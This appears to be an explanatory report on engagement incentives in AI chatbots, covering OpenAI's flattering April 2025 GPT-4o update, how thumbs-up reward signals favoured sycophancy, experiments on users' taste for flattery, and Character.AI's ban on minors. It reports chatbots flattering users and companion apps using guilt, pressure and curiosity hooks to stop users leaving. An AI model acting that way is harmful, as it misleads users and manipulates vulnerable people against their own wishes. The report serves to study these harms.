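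Starting values reliably change what people choose, and the choice may last. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* reports that only 9.1% of customers at Norway's horse-racing operator changed their loss limit during 2021. Operators have reason to set starting values high, and the Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural Risk Audit of Gambling Operator Platforms* (2022) found default stakes and deposits above the minimum. But no trial here has shown that a lower starting value for a limit reduces gambling.

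The strongest results come from low limits that players can't raise, at an operator with few legal competitors. Norway can enforce such limits because customers must prove their identity before they play. China wrote an equally strict gaming curfew but left identity checks to tens of thousands of companies.

### From betting to conversation

Betting limits restrict how much money people can risk, and losing enough money harms almost anyone. A time limit on a chatbot would be cruder, because it would interrupt someone writing software as well as someone avoiding their friends.

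Alternatively, a chatbot provider could follow Norway, which sets tighter limits on riskier games, and restrict romantic role-play more than homework help. These uses would be harder to tell apart than a lottery ticket and a slot machine, though, because a conversation can drift from one to the other.

Displacement would also be harder to prevent. Banks can block payments to an unlicensed casino, but a chatbot user can open a free rival in another tab or run a downloadable model on their own computer. A shared self-exclusion scheme would require providers to verify users' identities, and many people would reasonably object to that for a product they use to discuss their health or marriage.

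The financial obstacle may be smaller for a chatbot provider than for a bookmaker, because the provider can lose money on its heaviest flat-fee subscribers. It could limit their use without the losses a bookmaker would face, as long as they didn't cancel. If it sold advertising or charged by the message, its heaviest users could become its most valuable customers, as a bookmaker's are.

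## OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update and users' demand for flattery

Unlike a time limit, a less flattering chatbot doesn't slow down someone writing software. Whether the provider loses users over it depends on how much people like flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that drew public attention to this question.

### The version that won its test

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some of his colleagues didn't see why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

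That month, engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They built many candidate versions, picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. The winner was a version employees called HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and thought something was wrong with it. The team found its praise excessive and thought it did too much to keep conversations going. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, 25 April.

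Users started complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI told users that the restored version, which employees called GG, was more balanced. But GG was only a month old, and it was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just blamed for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding.

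OpenAI therefore removed the worst of the flattery within days but left a milder form in place until the summer. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. These cases can't show how much of the harm flattery caused.

The reversal is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up engagement for its users' sake, because the update had become an embarrassment by that Sunday. The decision to release it is more informative, because OpenAI chose to follow good test results despite its own staff's unease.

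HH also shows a weakness in counting return visits, which Microsoft's Bing team had treated as a sign of satisfaction. People came back to HH, but the count doesn't distinguish those who return for good advice from those who return for praise. HH differed from GG in other ways, so the test doesn't show how many of the extra visits were due to flattery.

### How thumbs-up ratings produced flattery

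A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company trains its updates. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, several reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

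The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

For example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Frank reply's total | Flattering reply's total |
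|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 33% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Once the ratings count for more than a third of the total, training favors flattery, even though the main signal still favors frankness. A threshold like this could explain why each change in the update looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, although the company thinks the changes may have caused the problem in combination.

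User approval influenced the update twice, first through ratings during training and then through A/B tests that helped OpenAI choose among the finished versions. If OpenAI had dropped only the ratings, it could still have picked the most flattering version because people returned to it.

OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the employees described a Slack channel about that problem. Both accounts may be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal review, but a release that went ahead despite an explicit warning is harder to excuse as an oversight. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

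OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would do less about flattery they enjoy for years.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

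In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a 69% fall in the prevalence of sycophancy for free users and a 75% fall for paying users, and labels both figures preliminary. Working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

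Like Facebook's 2018 feed change, this was a much stronger kind of restraint than TikTok's time limit because it gave users no prompt to dismiss.

Some users hated the less flattering GPT-5, saying that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but it restored the old model for paying subscribers after strong protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The customers OpenAI most needed to keep could therefore avoid the less flattering model. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

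OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users. One of the remaining users wrote, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it—without saying a word."

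The 0.1% figure also understates demand, because it appears to include free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one in 20 daily users paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even 2% is a small minority, so most subscribers had evidently switched to other models.

By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its users had warmer models to move to. OpenAI said that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The retirement therefore doesn't show that the company was willing to disappoint people who wanted warmth. It did disappoint some people who wanted a relationship, because GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails that discouraged the kind of attachment they had formed to GPT-4o, according to Fortune.

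### Code Orange and the choice of personalities

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of this from four employees with access to the company's Slack.

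The model of competing platforms described earlier predicts this kind of pressure, since a company that restrains itself alone can lose users to its rivals. But the reported goal doesn't show that OpenAI decided to bring flattery back, because a company can also attract 5% more daily users by making its chatbot faster or more accurate. TikTok's documents are more damaging, because they set the maximum drop in use that the time limit itself was allowed to cause. Still, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to make ChatGPT less validating that autumn would have had to argue against a company-wide target.

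That same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Users can now choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and adjust how warm and enthusiastic it is.

These options are a reasonable compromise if they change only the chatbot's tone. A friendly chatbot can still tell someone their business plan is bad. But some people who choose "friendly" may want one that won't, and a company under pressure to add users has a reason to provide it. Outsiders would need a sycophancy score for each setting to find out whether the friendlier ones are also more sycophantic.

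### What OpenAI reports about its 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (May 2026) promoted a new default model as "more useful and more enjoyable", with a more natural tone. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reports that OpenAI also said the model asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Such questions tend to prolong conversations, so asking fewer of them is a small restraint, but it also saves OpenAI computing costs.

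The next default models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, arrived in August. Their safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists no separate test for sycophancy. The closest is a test for emotional reliance, in which simulated users try to get the model to break OpenAI's rules on the subject over long conversations. Sol gave acceptable replies 96.1% of the time and Luna 96.5%, down from 98.9% for the previous default model.

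Sol's failure rate was therefore 3.9%, up from 1.1%. OpenAI didn't find this difference statistically significant, and it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than Sol on emotional reliance among teenagers. It also set a rule that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

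Emotional reliance and sycophancy are different problems. A chatbot can encourage someone to see their friends more often and still praise their bad ideas. OpenAI may be running the sycophancy tests it promised in 2025, but the August report doesn't show whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

### Whether people prefer flattery

The best-known evidence that flattery is good for business is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in Science by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. They found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the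 time.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how this affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up the chatbot either to take the participant's side about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove.

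After the live chat, people whose chatbot had sided with them felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, the researchers also varied the tone of the replies. Warm, human-like replies and neutral, machine-like ones had similar effects on people's judgment of the conflict. This suggests that choosing a colder personality in OpenAI's settings won't prevent the harm if the chatbot still agrees with everything.

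The experiments measured what people said they would do after a single exchange, so they can't show whether flattered users really return more often or tire of the praise. They also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took a neutral answer as approval. Instead, they compared answers that sided with the user to answers that disapproved. The results show that people would rather hear they were right about a quarrel than wrong, but not that they want more flattery than chatbots already offer.

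### An experiment with extra flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested that directly. In March 2026, the researchers recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each one ten decisions from a set of 30. These included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating someone's tax bill, and choosing how much to give a stranger. Many of the decisions affected how much participants earned.

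Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with a bot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or a chat with a more sycophantic version. The only difference was that the sycophantic bot was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes.

The ordinary bot was already sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic bot. After each chat, participants rated the conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in future. They knew the researchers would carry out this choice for a random 1% of them.

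| Outcome | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points |

These effects are tiny, and the last one falls just short of statistical significance. But its margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of 0.1, so any benefit to the company is probably negligible.

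The more sycophantic bot probably seemed less useful because it was less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary bot brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate where a correct answer existed. With the more sycophantic bot, people's choices hardly converged. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

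Participants didn't know whether a bot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but they were about 5 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. So the people who protested at losing GPT-4o weren't typical users, at least for short conversations about practical decisions.

To see what companies were supplying, the researchers sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, the share of supportive arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change.

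Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that the market isn't pushing companies towards more sycophancy. It isn't obviously pushing them towards less either, since new models across the industry showed no clear decline on this measure more than a year after OpenAI promised to deal with the problem. The comparison covers only the first reply in each conversation, so it would miss flattery that builds up over weeks of chat.

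### Why both results can hold

The two experiments compared different amounts of flattery.

| Experiment | Less flattering chatbot | More flattering chatbot | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproves of the user | Close to commercial models | More flattering |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Close to commercial models | Beyond commercial models | Less flattering, slightly |

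Both results make sense if people like flattery up to a point and then find it annoying or useless. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best.

The subject matter may also explain part of the difference. When money depends on the answer, people can see what bad advice cost them. Someone told they were right in an argument with their sister enjoys the answer immediately and may never connect it with how the relationship turns out. Extra flattery might therefore still benefit a company in personal conversations, which Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test.

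If companies have found the level of flattery that users like best, reducing it slightly should lose them few users, because small changes near a maximum have little effect. Suppose the loss of users grows with the square of the distance from the preferred level. Reducing flattery by four steps would then lose 16 times as many users as reducing it by one. The protests against GPT-5 are consistent with this pattern, since OpenAI had cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds in one release. But nobody has published a measurement of how the loss grows, and the pattern may be quite different for people who use a chatbot as a companion.

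HH is harder to explain. It was more flattering than GG, which was already too flattering for Altman, but people in the test returned to it more often. Other changes in the update may have brought them back, or the test may have ended before they tired of the praise; only OpenAI has the data to check.

### How flattery could survive without engagement metrics

So far, companies have had a reason to flatter because users reward it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe a reason that doesn't depend on anyone enjoying it. (This is Xiaoyu Cheng, not the Myra Cheng who led the experiments on personal conflicts.)

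In the model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is, based on something like mathematics scores. A user has a question in another field and doesn't know whether the chatbot is as reliable there. The company wants the user to think it is, because a user who becomes convinced that it isn't will leave.

The user starts with an expectation, and the chatbot has some evidence. Its honest estimate is a compromise between them:

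estimate = expectation + *β* × (evidence − expectation)

The more reliable the chatbot, the closer *β* is to 1. Suppose a homeowner expects their house to be worth $300,000, and the evidence points to $400,000. In an illustration, Cheng and Reshidi use a *β* of 0.97 for a chatbot as reliable as advertised, which would answer $397,000 here. They use 0.3 for one that is weaker in this field, so its honest answer would be $330,000.

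Reliable chatbots therefore give bolder answers, and a timid answer can reveal a weak one. This gives the company a reason to exaggerate, which is the opposite of sycophancy. The company chooses how the weaker chatbot should turn its estimates into answers, and tries to keep the following loss as small as possible:

loss = *M* + *D* × (average chance of a check) + average of [chance of a check × distortion²] ÷ 2*v*

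*M* measures how different the chatbot's answers look overall from those of a chatbot as reliable as advertised. *D* is the average damage to its reputation when a user checks an honest answer, which tends to be further from the truth if the chatbot is weaker than advertised. The last term is the extra damage from distortion (the gap between the answer and the chatbot's honest estimate). It is larger when *v*, the uncertainty that would remain with a chatbot as reliable as advertised, is small.

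What the company should do depends on which answers users check:

| What users check | Best policy for the company | Answer about the house |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stretch the gap from the user's expectation by 80% | $354,000 |
| A quarter of answers, at random | Stretch it by 19% | $336,000 |
| Every answer | Stretch it by 6% | $332,000 |
| Surprising answers more often | Shrink it in most cases | Usually below $330,000 |

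If users check all answers equally often, the company can't change the second term. If they mostly check answers that surprise them, it can avoid checks by keeping its answers close to what they already believe. In the illustration, the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. The best policy is then sycophantic for about 85% of the chatbot's estimates, but it still exaggerates the most surprising ones.

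Nothing in Cheng and Reshidi's model rewards agreement, so they conclude that removing such rewards from training wouldn't remove a company's incentive to give agreeable answers. By the same reasoning, a company that stopped tracking engagement metrics such as thumbs-up ratings, time spent and daily users would still gain from agreeable answers as long as it wanted customers to think its chatbot was reliable.

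The model is theoretical and includes no data on what companies do. It assumes that the company chooses its policy deliberately and that users know the policy, and there is no sign that OpenAI made HH flattering to avoid scrutiny. But something similar could happen by accident. If people check the answers that surprise them, they will catch more errors there and give those answers a thumbs-down, while errors in answers they agree with go unnoticed. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would reward agreement even if its users disliked flattery.

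The theory predicts that, for a given level of advertised reliability, sycophancy will fade on topics where a chatbot is nearly as good as advertised and on topics where it knows almost nothing. Researchers could test this. If people simply enjoy agreement, there is no obvious reason for sycophancy to fade in both cases.

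## Companion chat and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

The experiments on flattery suggest that a provider could flatter users slightly less and lose few of them. It would probably lose more by giving up warmth, since a large field experiment found that people use a warm chatbot considerably more than a neutral one.

### What warmth is worth to a provider

Agnes AI is a chatbot from Singapore that answers questions, makes small talk, and produces images, videos, slides and reports. In December 2025, an experiment there randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two personas for 18 days. The personas used the same language model, could do the same things, and differed only in their system prompts. One prompt told the chatbot to be warm, empathetic and engaging (a relational persona), and the other told it to be concise, neutral and focused on the task.

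Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, report the results:

| Outcome over 18 days | Effect of the relational persona |
|---|---|
| Chat rounds (a user's message and the response to it) | +24.2% |
| Total duration of sessions | +10.6% |
| Number of sessions | +8.1% |
| Files produced | +12.3% |

The rise in files suggests that the extra use wasn't all idle chat, though a count of files doesn't measure their quality.

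The persona's effect depended on what users came for. It made no detectable difference to the first session of users whose first message gave the chatbot a task. Users who came to socialize and users who came with questions both exchanged 16% more rounds, but only those with questions produced more files (19% more).

The largest effect was on return visits. After the first session, the number of sessions that users opened to socialize rose by 49.4%, compared with 12.2% for tasks. But the share of users who came back to socialize at all rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so much of the increase probably came from a small group who returned repeatedly.

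Li and colleagues calculated the 10.6% increase in duration from logarithms, which give less weight to the heaviest users. In a simpler analysis, the relational persona added 3.7 minutes per user, an increase of about 23% over the other group's average of about 15.7 minutes. The gap between the two percentages also suggests that warmth had its largest effect on people who already used the chatbot a lot.

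Over the 18 days, the effect of warmth on the number of sessions grew from 3% to 30%, while its effect on log duration shrank from 9% to 3%. As time went on, a company would therefore have valued warmth more if it judged its product by return visits, but less if it judged it by minutes.

A provider that switched from the relational persona to the neutral one would lose about a fifth of its chat rounds (1 − 1/1.242) and 7% of its sessions. It would also stop paying for the computation behind those rounds. It would probably lose money if it sold advertising, but it could save money if its users paid a flat fee and stayed.

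One of the researchers works for the company that makes Agnes. The experiment also covered only new users in their first weeks, so it can't show whether people tire of a warm chatbot or grow attached to it.

### Hooks and guilt at the moment of leaving

Some companion apps do more than sound warm. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the responses by hand.

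In five of the apps, 37% of the responses used guilt, pressure or curiosity to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of the responses from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used these tactics.

The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies asked for such responses. A language model trained on fiction and human conversation could produce a clingy character without instruction. But Flourish's result shows that a provider can avoid these responses, and a company that tests its own product could easily find them.

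To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
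|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than a neutral one did. The hint made them curious, and the other replies mostly made them angry or drew a polite apology. Enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

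The last column suggests that some of these tactics would drive users away. People who saw the most possessive replies were much more inclined to quit, so a company that cared only about retention would have a reason to remove those replies. It would keep the hint, which kept people chatting the longest and didn't raise their intention to quit. But participants rated a fictional app after one exchange, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night may eventually find it annoying.

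A provider would lose very little engagement by giving up the hint. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, including Flourish. If a fifth of conversations included a goodbye, responding to each one with a hint would add about 16 seconds to the average conversation. But people said goodbye more often in long conversations, in some cases in more than half of them, so the tactic mostly affects heavy users.

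A provider would therefore lose almost nothing if it stopped using these tactics, so stopping would be poor evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. Anyone with a phone could verify the change by repeating the audit.

### What is known about harm

People use companion chatbots partly because they help. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which talking to one reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who used general chatbots for emotional support. Some said they had become dependent on them. Many had started because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends, and most came to it gradually after using the chatbots for ordinary tasks such as schoolwork or planning. The study is too small to show how common these experiences are, but it suggests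 that people who use companion chat less won't necessarily spend more time with other people.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a month-long trial with 981 adults by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the results can't show what would have happened without one.

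The conditions the researchers did assign had smaller and more mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start was linked to well-being a year later only indirectly. People who had used the app intensively tended to keep doing so, and those who were still using it intensively reported lower well-being. In the statistical model, this lower well-being was linked mainly to spending less time with other people in person.

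These associations are small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route. Zhang and colleagues also measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Companion chat may have displaced friends, or people may have turned to it after losing friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

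About a quarter of those who answered had stopped using Character.AI. The people who had used it most intensively at the start were the least likely to have stopped. This weakens the business case for restraining companion chat to retain users, because that case depends on heavy users leaving if chat is not restrained.

Together, the studies give reason to worry about heavy companion use, but they don't show how much harm it causes. They provide even less evidence about minors, who were the subject of the lawsuits that led to changes at Character.AI.

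### How Character.AI removed teenagers from open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that Character.AI's chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him, and that the company had designed them to keep children "endlessly engaged". Other families also sued. No jury decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

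Before the ban, Character.AI tried milder measures. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a reminder for all users after an hour of chat, and a plan to show parents how long their children spent on the app and which characters they talked to most.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day until then and gradually lower that limit. The company said that users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform, so the initial limit would have affected only the heaviest users. The phase-out gave teenagers time to adjust, which matters for those who rely on a character, though nobody has shown that a month was the right length.

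The company was fairly open about its reasons. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In citing these concerns, the company accepted that the conversation itself could be a problem, not only sexual or violent content. The announcement came a day after two US senators proposed a bill to keep minors away from AI companions.

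SiliconANGLE reported that the ban would affect about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. The company based that figure on the ages users gave, so the true share of minors was probably higher.

### Checking ages

Removing a feature for minors works only if the company can tell which users are minors. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the company planned to look for signs of users' ages in their conversations and other activity. TechBriefly (2025) reported that it would combine its own tool with outside services such as Persona, which verifies identities. If these methods weren't enough, it could ask for a face scan or government ID.

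This is much less intrusive than asking everyone for identification, but it will miss some teenagers, especially those who gave a false age and write like adults. It will also mistake some adults for teenagers, who will then have to prove their age or lose their chats. A company that wants to keep users has a reason to set the threshold so that it misses more teenagers and flags fewer adults, and outsiders would need the company's own data to tell where it set the threshold.

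Outsiders have little evidence on how well the checks worked. In a lawsuit against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General instead objects that the company removed only open-ended chat and that minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up a story with the characters. Character.AI had said that it would build other things for teenagers to do, so this is more a criticism of how far the ban went than evidence that the company broke its promise.

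The ban could have greatly reduced teenagers' chatting on Character.AI even if many of them evaded it. If half of that chatting continued under false ages, the reduction would still be 50%, compared with the 1.4% TikTok measured from its default time limit. But these percentages describe use of one product, and some teenagers probably moved to another. If they moved to PolyBuzz or Talkie, manipulative replies to goodbyes were about twice as common there as on Character.AI in the 2025 audit.

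Character.AI could have measured some of this. Users who were 17 and a half when the ban began were probably much like those who had just turned 18, but only the younger group lost open-ended chat. Comparing the two groups' well-being and total screen time over the following months would have produced better evidence about cause and effect than either study of adults' voluntary use. However, many of the users who had just lost the feature might have refused to answer a survey.

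### Why the ban was easier to believe than a reminder

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat applied to every account the company identified as a minor's, without requiring a teenager or parent to change a setting. Teenagers could not dismiss it and continue the same conversation, as they can with a reminder that appears after an hour.

Parents, journalists and regulators could also check part of the ban by opening an account with a teenager's age and seeing whether open-ended chat was available. They couldn't find out how many minors remained under false ages, but somebody would have noticed if the company had quietly restored the feature for everyone. A company can weaken a reminder much less visibly, for instance by making its dismiss button easier to tap.

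The ban is weaker evidence of the company's intentions, because a company that cared only about money might have made the same decision. By October 2025, Character.AI faced several lawsuits over minors and questions from regulators, and each additional young user could bring another claim. As with the limits described earlier, self-interest makes the ban less of a sacrifice but gives the company a lasting reason to keep it.

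*Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* (2025) warned that the ban could affect Character.AI's bottom line. But figures from the company's bankruptcy a year later suggest that the ban may have cost it little at first, or even left it better off.

In 2025, Character.AI spent about $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If minors accounted for a tenth of both, removing them would have cost the company at most $530,000 a month in revenue and saved up to $1 million in computing. The savings would have exceeded the lost revenue as long as more than about half of the computing budget went to answering users rather than developing models. Minors probably also paid less than adults, which would make the lost revenue smaller.

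This calculation leaves out longer-term effects. Teenagers grow up, and investors value a start-up partly by how many users it has and how fast that number is growing, so Character.AI may have given up something valuable. But because the company had no profit, we can't assume that losing a tenth of its users meant losing a tenth of its profit.

### What stayed the same for adults

About nine-tenths of the company's users kept open-ended chat after the ban. An adult who spent six hours a day with a romantic character in October 2025 could still do so in December. The hourly reminder remained a soft limit, and the announcement did not address how characters respond when an adult says goodbye.

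In some ways, the company's financial interest in adults' attention was growing. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

There are good arguments for treating adults differently. They can decide for themselves how to spend an evening, and some have few other people to talk to. But adults can also have self-control problems, and manipulative replies can still harm them. The participants in the experiments on goodbyes were all adults. A provider could let adults chat for as long as they like and still stop its characters from pleading with them to stay.

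The courts may eventually give providers a reason to do so. In Watwe's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, predicted that the next wave of lawsuits would focus on harm to adults.

### Settlements, bankruptcy and a new owner

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders, agreed to settle the lawsuits brought by Garcia and several other families. The companies didn't disclose the terms, so the public can't tell whether the settlements require Character.AI to keep its restrictions on minors.

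On 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban took effect, the company filed for bankruptcy. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and didn't mention the ban. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company cited its high costs, potential liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators.

The company's finances had been poor long before it banned minors from open-ended chat. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that it had struggled with profitability "at all times". Between January and August 2026, it spent an average of $7 million a month on computing and $2.5 million on staff. Even its best month's revenue wouldn't have covered the computing costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal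 costs had contributed to its failure, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

The ban may have made it harder to attract users or investors, but nothing the company has said supports blaming the ban for the bankruptcy. The case doesn't prove that protecting minors would ruin other companion providers. A more obvious lesson is that very long conversations can be a poor business when each reply costs money and few users pay.

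The bankruptcy is a harder test of whether the ban will last. In 2025, Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said that a backlash from users wouldn't change the decision, but he could speak for the company only while he ran it. A year later, it had a different chief executive and was looking for a buyer.

On 2 December 2026, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and models with a bid worth more than $32 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer was formed only in November and belongs to a venture fund. Disney is paying a further $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

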